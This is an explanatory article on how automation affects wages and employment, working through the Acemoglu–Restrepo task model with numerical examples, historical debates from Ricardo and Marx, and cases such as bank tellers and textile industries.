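# How capital accumulation and better machines offset job displacement by automation

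## Tasks, machines and the demand for labour

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people did before. Its immediate effect on workers is clear, since a car maker that installs welding robots needs fewer welders. Its effect on the overall demand for labour, the amount of work that employers across the economy want to hire at a given wage, is harder to establish because cheaper production leads to other changes. Customers buy more when prices fall, firms invest in more machines, engineers improve existing ones, and new kinds of work appear that only people can do.

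Much current research on the combined effect of these changes rests on models by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018), they describe how the cost savings from automation help offset job displacement, and how two other forces add to this offset: capital accumulation (growth in the stock of machines, buildings and software through investment) and the deepening of automation (improvement of machines in tasks they already do). They judge the combined offset incomplete. Even where these forces are strong, automation raises output per worker more than it raises wages, so workers' share of national income shrinks.

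### Ricardo and the compensation theory

Economists have argued over how machinery affects workers since the early factories. The English economist David Ricardo long believed that labour-saving machinery benefited every class, apart from the inconvenience of moving people and capital from one trade to another. He reasoned that if new machines quadrupled the output of stockings from the same labour while demand only doubled, the stocking trade would dismiss some of its workers. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owners, wanting a return, would use it to hire as much labour as before to make something else. Money wages would hold steady and goods would get cheaper. In 1821, in a new chapter called "On Machinery" in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo kept this view for landlords and capitalists but gave it up for labourers.

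Ricardo argued from a numerical example. A capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities owns £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and implements and £13,000 is in the food and necessities that support his workers through the year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 as profit, a return of 10 per cent, and begins the next year with £13,000 again. He then sets half the workers to building a machine, and at the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000, the machine, the remaining goods and the old buildings and implements are still worth £20,000 in total. But he has only £5,500 left to pay wages, instead of £13,000, so his demand for labour has dropped by almost three-fifths. He has no reason to regret this, because his profit is the same. In Ricardo's terms, a machine can reduce the gross produce,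 which supports the workers, while maintaining the net produce, which guides the employer's decisions.

Ricardo's example is more extreme than the conclusion he drew from it. It assumes that the capitalist turns an existing wage fund into machinery all at once, but Ricardo conceded that real inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how newly saved capital is used. He also thought the loss would be temporary. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more out of the same profit, and these yearly savings would soon create a fund larger than the one the machine had absorbed. He opposed any discouragement of machinery because capital would otherwise go abroad and employ nobody at home. Yet he did not fully return to his earlier optimism. He wrote that as capital grows, an increasing share of it goes into machines, so demand for labour rises less than in proportion to capital.

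Other economists kept the view that Ricardo had abandoned. Nassau Senior argued in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that wages depend on the fund for maintaining labourers relative to the number of labourers, and that machinery can lower the general rate of wages only in two exceptional cases. Karl Marx named this school in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of the first volume of *Capital*, and listed Senior, James Mill and John Stuart Mill among its members. He said they believed that a machine that displaces workers necessarily frees enough capital to employ those same workers again.

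Marx answered with the example of a carpet factory that employs 100 men at £30 a year each. The owner replaces 50 of them with machinery that costs £1,500, exactly their yearly wages, which leaves no money to rehire anyone. Had the machinery cost £1,000, the remaining £500 would have paid for about 16 of the 50, and fewer still once those 16 needed materials to work on. Marx granted that displaced people do find other jobs, but only through "new and additional capital that is seeking investment". He also granted that cheap machine-made cloth sells in far greater quantities and so creates work for those who supply the raw material. Once both sides accept these points, they disagree mostly about how much new capital arrives, how soon, and how much more people buy at the lower price.

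Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2025), in *New technologies and employment*, sort the old arguments into four channels and attach the standard objections to each:

- Making the new machines creates jobs. But a machine is worth buying only if the labour that goes into it costs less than the labour it saves, and where it merely replaces worn-out equipment there is no compensation at all.
- Lower costs lead to lower prices and higher sales. Firms with little competition can keep the saving for themselves, however, and gloomy expectations can delay spending.
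- Firms that do keep the saving may invest it. They may also wait, or invest in something that needs few workers.
- Unemployment pushes wages down until hiring picks up, although lower wages also mean that workers buy less.

Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz treat the net effect as an empirical question and think the classical scheme is still a proper benchmark for judging artificial intelligence. The scheme does not provide a single set of equations for adding up the channels, but the task model does so for several of them.

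### Why economists turned to tasks

The labour share is the part of national income, or of an industry's value added, that goes to workers; in the models below, the rest is the capital share. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, put the long-run average of the labour share at about two-thirds, with a decline in recent decades. The rental rate is capital's equivalent of the wage: the cost of using one unit of capital for one period, whether a firm leases the machine or buys it with its own money.

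The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how strongly the ratio of capital to labour responds to their relative price. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers and firms then use 1 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is one, and income divides between capital and labour as before because the extra quantity makes up for the lower price. If the elasticity is below one, firms respond less and capital's share of income falls as machines get cheaper, whereas an elasticity above one means the share rises. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, place most estimates between 0.5 and 1, though a well-known cross-country comparison by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found an elasticity above one.

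Most economic models treat new technology as something that makes capital or labour more productive, as if there were more of it. Output is then Y = F(A_K·K, A_L·L), where K is capital, L is labour, and A_K and A_L are their productivities. If labour becomes 1 per cent more productive, the wage changes by 1 − s_K/ε per cent, where s_K is the capital share and ε the elasticity of substitution. With a capital share of 0.4, the wage rises by 0.6 per cent at an elasticity of one and by 0.2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. If capital becomes more productive instead, the wage rises at any elasticity. So for realistic numbers, better machines cannot lower wages in such a model, and Ricardo's redundant labourers cannot occur. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that it omits the distinctive feature of automation, which is that machines take over particular tasks.

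Those pieces are tasks. Restrepo (2023) explains in *Automation* that to produce a car, a firm has to design it, procure parts, assemble them, weld them and so on, and that it can use people or, where the technology exists, machines for each of these. He treats the two as perfect substitutes within a single task, so a weld counts the same whether a person or a machine makes it. This is a simplification, and Restrepo names cases where it fails, such as machines that still need an operator, or customers who would rather deal with a person. A task is smaller than a job. To use an example from Nakamura and Zeira, a taxi driver drives, makes arrangements with passengers and collects fares, and a self-driving car takes over only the driving, even if the driver loses the whole job.

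Nakamura and Zeira trace the first task model to David Champernowne in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, machines, and economic growth*, used a task model in a theory of growth and showed that inventions which save labour but require more capital are adopted only in countries with high productivity. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down, and nonroutine tasks, which do not. Computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive in nonroutine ones. Their examples of nonroutine work included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. Machines now do both, so the boundary between the two kinds of task moves. In 2011 Acemoglu and David Autor brought machines and workers of different skills into one model of who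 does which task. Acemoglu and Restrepo developed their own version from this work.

### The model in symbols

The tasks that production requires can be represented as points on a line from N−1 to N. The line always has length one, so the length of any segment is the fraction of all tasks it contains. Automation technology allows machines to do the tasks up to a point I, and only people can do those beyond it. In task i, one unit of labour produces γL(i) and one unit of capital produces γM(i). The tasks are ordered so that labour's productivity relative to capital, γL(i)/γM(i), rises with i.

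Firms may not use a machine even if it can do a task. With a wage W and a rental rate R, one unit of task i costs W/γL(i) when a person does it and R/γM(i) when a machine does. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that the machine is strictly cheaper at the boundary I, which implies that it is also cheaper for every task below I. If wages were too low for this to hold, people would still do some tasks below I, and inventions that raised I would change nothing. Ricardo recognised the same condition when he wrote that machinery and labour compete constantly, and that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour rises".

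The simplest version of the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to one. Buyers then spend the same amount on every task, whatever it costs. As a result, the capital stock K spreads evenly over the I−N+1 tasks that machines do, and the labour force L spreads evenly over the remaining N−I. Multiplying the contributions of all tasks together gives total output:

Y = B · (K/(I−N+1))^(I−N+1) · (L/(N−I))^(N−I)

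The term B combines the productivities. Its logarithm is the sum of ln γM(i) over the tasks machines do and ln γL(i) over the tasks people do. The equation for output is a Cobb–Douglas function, the standard textbook formula, except that its exponents are the fractions of tasks that machines and people do rather than fixed numbers. Automation therefore changes the formula itself.

Wages follow directly. Each task receives an equal slice of total spending, so people, who do a fraction N−I of the tasks, receive that fraction of income. With competitive markets this means:

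W = (N−I) · Y/L

R = (I−N+1) · Y/K

labour share = W·L/Y = N−I

Technology can change in four ways in this model. Labour-augmenting progress raises γL, so people get more done in their existing tasks. Automation raises I, so machines can do tasks that only people could do before. Deepening raises γM in tasks to the left of I, where machines are already used. The creation of new tasks raises N. These tasks, in which people have the advantage, appear at the right-hand end of the line, and the oldest tasks drop off at the left because the line's length stays at one. Including new tasks corrects a problem in Zeira's 1998 model, in which the labour share eventually falls to zero, a result not seen in any economy's statistics.

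Total wages, W·L, equal labour's share, N−I, times output, Y. When I rises, the share falls because labour loses tasks (the displacement effect), while output rises because the machines are cheaper (the productivity effect). In the examples of Ricardo's capitalist and Marx's carpet maker, the share falls and nothing makes up for it. The compensation theorists, on the other side of the old dispute, assumed that output, or new capital, would always rise enough to offset the loss.

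### A baseline in numbers

All later calculations use the same example economy. Tasks run from 0 to N = 1, and machines do the first 40 per cent of them, so I = 0.40. The economy has one unit of capital and one of labour, and all productivities equal 1, so B also equals 1. Each machine task therefore gets 1/0.40 = 2.5 units of capital, and each human task gets 1/0.60 = 1.67 units of labour. Output is 2.5^0.40 × 1.67^0.60 = 1.443 × 1.359 = 1.96.

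| Quantity | Symbol | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Newest task | N | 1 |
| Limit of automation | I | 0.40 |
| Capital stock | K | 1 |
| Labour force | L | 1 |
| Output | Y | 1.96 |
| Wage | W | 1.176 |
| Rental rate | R | 0.784 |
| Labour share | N−I | 0.60 |

Workers receive 1.176 and owners of capital receive 0.784, which add up to the total output of 1.96. Because every productivity is 1, these are also the costs of doing a task by hand and by machine. The machine is a third cheaper, so the adoption condition holds, and firms would automate the next task as soon as a machine could do it.

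The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios and changes are meaningful. The labour share of 0.60 is a little under the historical two-thirds, and the capital share of 0.40 is at the top of the 0.3 to 0.4 range that Acemoglu and Restrepo use. Two features of the set-up are artificial. Labour is fixed at one unit, so any fall in demand for it lowers the wage and never causes unemployment. The labour share also equals the fraction of tasks that people do only because the elasticity of substitution is one. At an elasticity of 0.5, the lower end of the usual estimates, workers in the same economy would receive 69 per cent of its income while still doing 60 per cent of the tasks.

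## Losing tasks and saving costs: the immediate effect of automation

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work immediately, but the investment that automation attracts takes years to arrive. This section therefore holds the capital stock K and the labour force L fixed. Automation then affects the wage only through the displacement effect and the productivity effect, and the task model gives a formula for each.

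### Deriving the two effects

The wage in the model is W = (N−I)·Y/L. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so with L fixed a small rise in I changes the wage by:

d ln W/dI = −1/(N−I) + d ln Y/dI

The left-hand side is the proportional change in the wage per unit of I. Multiplying by 0.01 gives the effect of automating one more task in every hundred.

The term −1/(N−I) is the displacement effect. People who lose a task move into the remaining tasks, where each extra person adds less to output. Losing a task lowers the wage more when people have fewer tasks left. If people do 60 of every hundred tasks, losing one removes a sixtieth of their work and lowers the wage by 1.7 per cent, but if they do only 20, losing one lowers it by 5 per cent.

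The productivity effect, d ln Y/dI, comes from the output equation. Differentiating the logarithm of output leaves a comparison between two ways of doing task I:

d ln Y/dI = ln(γM(I)·K/(I−N+1)) − ln(γL(I)·L/(N−I))

The first logarithm contains what one machine task's worth of capital would produce in task I, and the second contains what one human task's worth of labour would produce there. Each task receives the same spending, Y, so a machine task uses Y/R units of capital and a human task uses Y/W units of labour. Substituting these makes Y cancel, and the full wage equation becomes:

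d ln W/dI = −1/(N−I) + [ln(W/γL(I)) − ln(R/γM(I))]

The term in square brackets is the gap between the cost of doing task I by hand and by machine. For small gaps it is roughly the percentage saved. It is always positive because firms adopt only machines that are cheaper, so automation always raises output. But the term may be too small to outweigh the displacement effect. If people do 60 per cent of tasks, the wage rises only if the term exceeds 1/0.60, or 1.67, which means the task must cost at least 5.3 times as much by hand as by machine. In that case, a machine that halves the cost of a task saves the firm money but lowers the wage.

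### The example economy with five more tasks in a hundred

In the baseline economy, machines do 40 per cent of tasks. Suppose an invention lets them do 45 per cent, while every productivity stays at 1.

| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of automation, I | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Output, Y | 1.960 | 1.990 | +1.5% |
| Wage, W | 1.176 | 1.095 | −6.9% |
| Rental rate, R | 0.784 | 0.896 | +14% |
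| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.55 | −5 points |

The one unit of labour now covers 55 per cent of tasks instead of 60 per cent, so each human task gets 1.82 units of labour, up from 1.67. Each machine task gets 2.22 units of capital, down from 2.5. Labour has become relatively abundant and capital relatively scarce, so wages fall and the return to capital rises. Output grows by 0.03, but owners of capital gain 0.11 and workers lose 0.08.

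The wage equation gives a slightly smaller fall because it is exact only for very small steps. At baseline prices, the displacement effect is −8.3 per cent and the productivity effect is +2.0 per cent, for a total of −6.3 per cent. But as firms automate, the wage falls and the rental rate rises, which shrinks the machine's cost advantage from 33 per cent to 18 per cent. The last tasks automated therefore save less than the first, so output rises by 1.5 per cent rather than 2.0 per cent.

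All this describes the economy before anyone builds more machines. The higher rental rate makes investment more attractive, and enough investment would reverse the fall in the wage in this example.

### So-so technologies

The displacement effect depends only on how many tasks people lose, while the productivity effect also depends on how good the machines are. So among technologies that take over the same tasks, those that cut costs the least harm wages the most. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies", which are good enough for firms to adopt but not much cheaper than the workers they replace.

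In the example economy, machines again take over five more tasks in every hundred, but their productivity in those tasks now varies. People's productivity in the same tasks would still be 1.

| Machine productivity in the new tasks | Change in output | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | +0.5% | −7.9% |
| 1 | +1.5% | −6.9% |
| 4.2 | +9.1% | 0.0% |
| 10 | +13.9% | +4.4% |

At 0.82, the machine is barely worth using. It is 19 per cent cheaper than a person at the old prices, but the two cost almost the same once the wage has fallen and the rental rate has risen. Workers therefore bear nearly the whole displacement effect, with almost no cost savings to offset it. At 4.2, the savings fully offset the displacement effect, and workers gain before new capital arrives only above that value.

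The table compares only machines that displace equal amounts of work, but a highly productive technology may well spread to more tasks than a mediocre one. If machines with a productivity of 4.2 took over ten more tasks in every hundred instead of five, the wage would fall by nearly 2 per cent. Highly productive machines can therefore still lower the wage, although they do less damage per lost task.

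In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2020), Acemoglu says that devices such as supermarket self-checkouts and automated telephone menus reduce firms' costs "a little bit but don't increase productivity by much". Scanning groceries at a self-checkout takes no less effort than before, but an unpaid customer does it. The shop's saving therefore overstates the gain to society, because it leaves out the customer's time.

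Firms can even adopt machines that make the economy as a whole poorer. Acemoglu and Restrepo point to subsidies for capital, and to wages above what workers could produce in their next-best use. Subsidies lower the price a firm pays for a machine below its real cost, and such wages raise the price of labor above its real cost. A machine can then save the firm money without saving the economy anything, and the productivity effect that should soften the loss of tasks disappears.

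Restrepo adds a second condition in a model with many groups of workers, where capital has had time to adjust. In that model, automation lowers a group's real wage only if the cost savings are small and the group's members have trouble moving into other tasks. If they could move by accepting small pay cuts, they would share the loss with everyone else, and all wages would rise. The example economy has only one kind of worker, who moves freely, so its wage loss comes entirely from the fixed stock of capital.

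### Why more productive capital or labour gives a different answer

Acemoglu and Restrepo name several economists who model automation as more productive capital: Laurence Kotlikoff and Jeffrey Sachs, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, and William Nordhaus. Others model it as more productive labour. In the example economy, both approaches get even the direction of the wage change wrong.

Suppose an economist observes only that output has risen by 1.5 per cent, and attributes the rise to better capital. Each 1 per cent increase in capital's productivity raises output by s_K per cent and the wage by s_K/ε per cent, where s_K is the capital share and ε is the elasticity of substitution. If s_K is 0.40, capital must have become nearly 4 per cent more productive. The economist would then conclude that the wage has risen by 1.5 per cent if ε is one, or by 3 per cent, along with a higher labour share,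 if ε is 0.5.

If better labour accounts for the same growth, wages rise by 1.5 per cent at an elasticity of one and by 0.5 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5.

Better capital always raises the wage in these models because they assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. With only two inputs, more of one then makes the other more valuable, so a firm with more or better machines gains more from an extra worker. Automation need not raise the wage, because the machines take over tasks that workers did. In the example, automation changes the exponents on capital and labour in the output equation from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.45 and 0.55. Multiplying K or L by a productivity number changes output but not the exponents, so no combination of better capital and better labour can reproduce this change.

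This shows only that an economist who starts from the older formulas has ruled out the possibility of automation lowering wages before looking at any data, not that automation lowers wages in practice. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider this a serious defect in the formulas, partly because of their own estimates of what industrial robots did to local wages.

### How much capital an economy needs before the wage rises

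The calculations so far use an elasticity of one. Acemoglu and Restrepo also give a case where the elasticity is 0.7, roughly the middle of most estimates, and people and machines are equally productive in every task. The result depends on the capital–output ratio, the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output. Where capital is plentiful, machines are cheap to rent and wages are high, so replacing a person with a machine saves a lot.

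In this case, firms have no reason to automate the next task if the ratio is below 2, because the machine would cost more than the worker. Between 2 and 6.5, firms automate the task, but the displacement effect dominates, so the wage falls. Above 6.5, the saving is large enough for the wage to rise. The United States has a ratio of about 3.

The upper limit seems too high. A lower limit of 2 implies that machines do 40 per cent of tasks, and at that share the paper's own formulas give an upper limit of about 4.6. The conclusion still holds, because a ratio of 3 is also within this narrower range. At that ratio, the formulas give a labour share of 66 per cent, close to the historical average, and imply that a machine does the next task for 40 per cent of what a worker costs. Even this saving offsets only about half of the displacement effect.

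Acemoglu and Restrepo offer the case in a footnote to show that wages can fall under ordinary assumptions. It is not an estimate for the American economy. Real machines are much better than people at some tasks and very bad at others, and the effect on wages depends on the size of the cost saving at the margin.

### Jobs in the industry that automates

The wage equation treats the economy as a single producer. In practice, the savings first lower prices in one industry, such as cloth or steel, and employment there depends on how customers respond. The price elasticity of demand measures this response. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 per cent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 2 per cent.

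Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses a simple model of the textile industry. Output is A·L, where L is the number of textile workers and A is output per worker. Competition keeps the price equal to the labour cost of a unit, W/A, where W is the wage. When A rises by 1 per cent, the price falls by 1 per cent and sales rise by η per cent, where η is the elasticity of demand. Each unit needs 1 per cent less labour, so employment changes by η − 1 per cent. Jobs grow if demand is elastic (η > 1) and shrink if it is inelastic (η < 1).

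Ricardo's stocking trade fits this rule. Output per worker quadrupled but demand only doubled, so the trade would have needed half its workers. If the price had fallen to a quarter of its original level, the elasticity of demand would have been 0.5.

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew strongly. Steel and car making also added workers for decades while productivity rose. Employment later fell. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while the number in primary steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000.

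Bessen explains the rise and the fall with one idea, which he takes from the French engineer Jules Dupuit. People have many possible uses for a product and value them differently. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, but curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. While the price is high, most uses are still out of reach, and each price cut brings in many of them. Once cloth is cheap enough for nearly all of them, further cuts sell little more. His rough estimates of the elasticity of demand follow this pattern:

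| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Rising incomes alone would not explain this change. Between 1810 and 2011, real output per person in the United States rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell to around a thousandth of its earlier level. Growth in each industry also began with an invention: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913.

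The model tracks per-person demand very closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a flexible curve will usually fit a series that climbs for a century and then levels off. Bessen leaves out substitute products, and his employment predictions are too high once imports start to matter, after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles. Still, as a matter of arithmetic, he is right that an industry can add workers while output per worker rises thirtyfold only if sales rise even faster.

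Applying his threshold of one to automation is more doubtful, because in his model technology makes workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks. He defends this by observing that occupations are rarely automated completely. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operators, largely to automation. But workers can lose many tasks without their occupation disappearing, and those losses raise the threshold because part of what customers pay then covers machines instead of labor.

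Restrepo's formula for an automating firm, compared with similar firms that do not automate, makes this precise:

% change in employment = (η − ε) × % fall in unit cost − % of labour's tasks lost

If a single small producer has the baseline economy's technology and prices, and machines take over five more of every hundred tasks, its workers lose 8.3 per cent of their tasks and its unit cost falls by 2.0 per cent. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is one, employment there grows only if the elasticity of demand is above 5.1. In Bessen's table, only demand for cars in 1910 was that elastic. Larger savings lower the threshold, to about 2 if machines do the newly automated tasks for a fifth of what they cost by hand. So-so technologies, which save little, are therefore bad for jobs inside the automating industry as well as for the general wage.

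### Bank tellers and cash machines

The best-known case of automation without job losses is the bank teller. Cash machines, which appeared in the 1970s, took over two of the tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. According to *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), there were 31 machines for every million Americans in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000. A transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter, so cash machines saved banks a lot of money, unlike so-so technologies.

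Yet the number of tellers did not fall. Bessen (2015), in *Tellers, toil and technology*, gives two reasons. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also came to spend less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them loans and other services.

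Multiplying Bessen's two figures gives about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches overall. The new branches made up for most of the labour saved there, and jobs elsewhere must have helped keep the national total steady.

Cash machines were also not the only reason banks opened new branches. American law had long restricted where banks could open them, and these restrictions loosened over the same period. David Autor, whom Oks quotes, mentions deregulation alongside lower costs. In Louisiana State University's *The Case of the Disappearing Bank Branches*, finance professor Rajesh Narayanan likewise describes a forty-year expansion "fostered by deregulation". Without a comparison between banks that faced different rules, it is hard to say how many branches would have opened without cash machines.

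The number of bank tellers in the United States has since fallen. An earlier edition of *Tellers*, part of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job guide, reported 560,000 tellers in 2010 and projected almost no change by 2020. The current edition (2026) reports 339,200 in 2025, a fall of 39 per cent, and projects a further 13 per cent decline by 2035. The number of bank branches also fell, by 19 per cent between 2014 and 2024, according to *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025).

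Oks attributes the decline to the smartphone, because banking apps removed most reasons to visit a branch, while cash machines had taken over only some of the work inside it. He notes that teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, which suggests that the financial crisis was not the main cause, and that branches closed fastest in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first. Using mobile-phone location data, the Richmond Fed (2025) found that branch visits dropped steeply between 2019 and 2021, and it links the closures that followed to mobile and online banking. The pandemic makes it difficult to tell how much of that drop reflects a lasting change of habit, but the decline had begun well before.

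Tellers kept their jobs as long as cheaper branches led banks to open more of them. Textile jobs followed a similar path over a longer period, but in Bessen's account cloth buyers gradually ran out of new uses for cloth, whereas bank customers found another way to get the same service. A falling price protects jobs only while people still want the part of the product that workers supply.

### Jobs in other industries, and the limits of demand elasticities

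Cost savings also create work outside the industry that automates. Suppose a household spends £100 a year on cloth and the price halves. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, it buys 41 per cent more cloth but spends only £71, leaving £29 for other things. Spending that money on restaurants, furniture or other purchases creates jobs that at least match those the weavers lose. Firms that use cloth can also lower their prices, leaving their customers with more to spend.

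Elastic demand reverses this flow. With an elasticity of 2, the household buys four times as much cloth and spends £200 on it, taking the extra £100 from the rest of its budget. The cloth industry hires, while other industries sell less. In both cases the household is better off because cloth is cheaper, and the elasticity mainly determines which industries receive its spending.

Restrepo uses this point to argue against economists who treat demand elasticities as the key to automation's overall effect. Elasticities determine how much spending moves between firms and industries, which has no clear effect on total labour demand. Suppose £1 million of spending shifts from industries that pay 60 per cent of their revenue to workers to an industry that has automated and pays 55 per cent. The automating industry pays £550,000 more in wages and the others pay £600,000 less. A study of the automating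 industry would report growing employment, although labour demand across the economy had fallen slightly.

Studying only the automating industry can also exaggerate the harm. If demand is inelastic, that industry sheds workers, but the money its customers save supports jobs elsewhere. The problem is worst in comparisons between firms, because a firm that cuts its costs takes customers from its rivals. Some of the growth in bank branches may have come at rivals' expense, since Bessen says that banks opened them to compete for market share.

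Restrepo's objection seems right for the general level of wages, because the wage equation includes the cost saving and the share of tasks lost but not the elasticity of demand for cloth. Shifts between industries would matter more if industries employed very different kinds of workers, and Restrepo's model allows for this. But he cites work with Acemoglu that found automation has changed the mix of American industries only slightly since 1980.

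The objection weakens Bessen's argument less than it might appear to, because he set out to explain employment in the affected industry, not the wider economy. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may force workers into disruptive moves to new industries and occupations. The elasticity of demand helps determine how many workers have to move, which mattered much more to a weaver in 1960 than the average wage did.

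## How new investment raises wages after automation

When machines took over five more tasks in every hundred in the example economy, the wage fell by 6.9 per cent and the rental rate rose by 14 per cent, from 0.784 to 0.896. Those figures assume that nobody reacts to the higher rental rate. But a new machine now earns its owner more than before, so investment rises and the capital stock grows. As the capital stock grows, the wage recovers and can end up above its old level.

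### From a higher rental rate to a higher wage

The money for new machines can come from households that save more or from investors abroad. Marx insisted that displaced workers find other jobs only when new capital is invested. In the task model, automation raises the return on capital, which attracts this new investment.

More machines can help people who have just lost work to machines, because the new machines go into tasks that machines already do. If the capital stock in the example grows by 27 per cent, each machine task gets 2.83 units of capital instead of 2.22, while each human task still gets 1.82 units of labour. Human tasks are now scarcer relative to machine tasks, and because production needs both, firms will pay more for an extra hour of human work.

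Acemoglu and Restrepo call capital and labour q-complements, because under constant returns to scale more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a firm doubles both its workers and its machines. It is now two copies of the original firm, so an extra worker adds as much as before. Doubling only the workers would have made an extra worker less useful, because more people would share each machine. The added machines must therefore have raised the value of an extra worker.

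When the elasticity of substitution is one, each additional 1 per cent of capital raises the wage in the newly automated economy by 0.45 per cent and lowers the rental rate by 0.55 per cent. The high return that led to the investment therefore gradually disappears as capital accumulates.

| Stage | Capital | Output | Wage | Rental rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 1.960 | 1.176 | 0.784 | 0.60 |
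| Just after automation | 1 | 1.990 | 1.095 | 0.896 | 0.55 |
| Wage back at its old level | 1.17 | 2.138 | 1.176 | 0.820 | 0.55 |
| Rental rate back at its old level | 1.27 | 2.219 | 1.220 | 0.784 | 0.55 |

The wage returns to its old level once capital has grown by 17 per cent. The rental rate is then still almost 5 per cent above its starting level, so investors have reason to keep adding capital. If they do so until the extra return is gone, capital will have grown by 27 per cent in total and the wage will be 1.220, 3.8 per cent higher than before automation.

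### Why the average wage must rise if the rental rate returns

The gain in the last row does not depend on the particular numbers. All income goes to either labour or capital, so Y = WL + RK. Writing s_L for the labour share, the proportional change in income is:

d ln Y = s_L·(d ln W + d ln L) + (1−s_L)·(d ln R + d ln K)

Output can also grow because the economy uses more labour, uses more capital, or gets more from the same amounts of both. Call the last part the productivity gain, g. Then:

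d ln Y = s_L·d ln L + (1−s_L)·d ln K + g

Subtracting one equation from the other removes L, K and Y:

s_L·d ln W + (1−s_L)·d ln R = g

The productivity gain must therefore raise the wage, the rental rate or both. In the example, the gain is worth 2.0 per cent of output at baseline prices. Just after automation, the wage falls by 6.3 per cent and the rental rate rises by 14.5 per cent, also at baseline prices. Weighting these changes by 0.6 and 0.4 gives −3.8 and +5.8, which sum to 2.0 per cent.

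If the rental rate then returns to its old level, d ln R is zero and the wage must rise by g/s_L, or 3.4 per cent. (The table has 3.8 per cent because a higher wage increases the saving on each further task automated.) The displacement effect drops out of the formula because it could lower the wage only while capital was scarce. When firms can rent as many machines as they like at the old price, a cheaper way of producing gives them a profit at the old wage. They expand and compete for workers until higher wages have eliminated that profit.

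Automation can lower or raise wages in the same economic model, depending on whether capital is fixed or can accumulate. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) finds that automation may reduce wages when capital is fixed, then develops a fuller version of the model in which capital accumulates.

The usual summary, that all the gains go to labour, refers to the gain that remains after paying for the additional capital at the old rate of return. In the example, output rises by 0.26, of which workers receive 0.04 and owners of capital 0.21. The owners receive more because they supply 27 per cent more capital, while the return on each unit stays the same. Somebody had to give up consumption to provide those machines.

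### Simon's version

The economist Herbert Simon published this argument in 1965, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) reconstructs it from the book. Simon began with horses, whose numbers fell soon after demand for them did. The number of workers need not fall in the same way, so his model treats labour as the only input in fixed supply.

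The model has a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital. Making one unit takes an amount a of labour and an amount b of capital. With a wage w and an interest rate r, competition makes the cost equal to the price of one:

w·a + (1+r)·b = 1

Suppose a unit of output requires 0.5 units of labour (a) and 0.4 units of capital (b), and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The wage is then 1.16. A new process needs less labour (0.4) and more capital (0.45), and at the old wage it costs 6 per cent less. Firms adopt it, and if the interest rate stays at 5 per cent, the wage must rise to 1.32 for cost to equal price again. The interest rate would have to reach 19 per cent to hold the wage at 1.16. Simon thought technology could lower wages only if a new process needed so much more capital that capital became scarce and interest rates rose sharply.

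### Caselli and Manning's conditions

Simon's economy has one good and one kind of worker. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, rediscovered the result and extended it to many goods and many types of worker. They assume constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate. The technology may replace workers, assist them or take any other form, as long as it makes production cheaper at given wages and prices.

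Under these assumptions, new technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker. The average wage also rises if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. An earlier draft, Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), contains the proofs.

The rental rate of investment goods depends on their price as well as on interest and depreciation. If a machine costs £100, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the machine loses 10 per cent of its value a year, using it costs £15 a year. If the machine's price rises to £120 while consumer prices and the interest rate stay the same, using it costs £18 a year. That increase can absorb gains that would otherwise have gone to workers.

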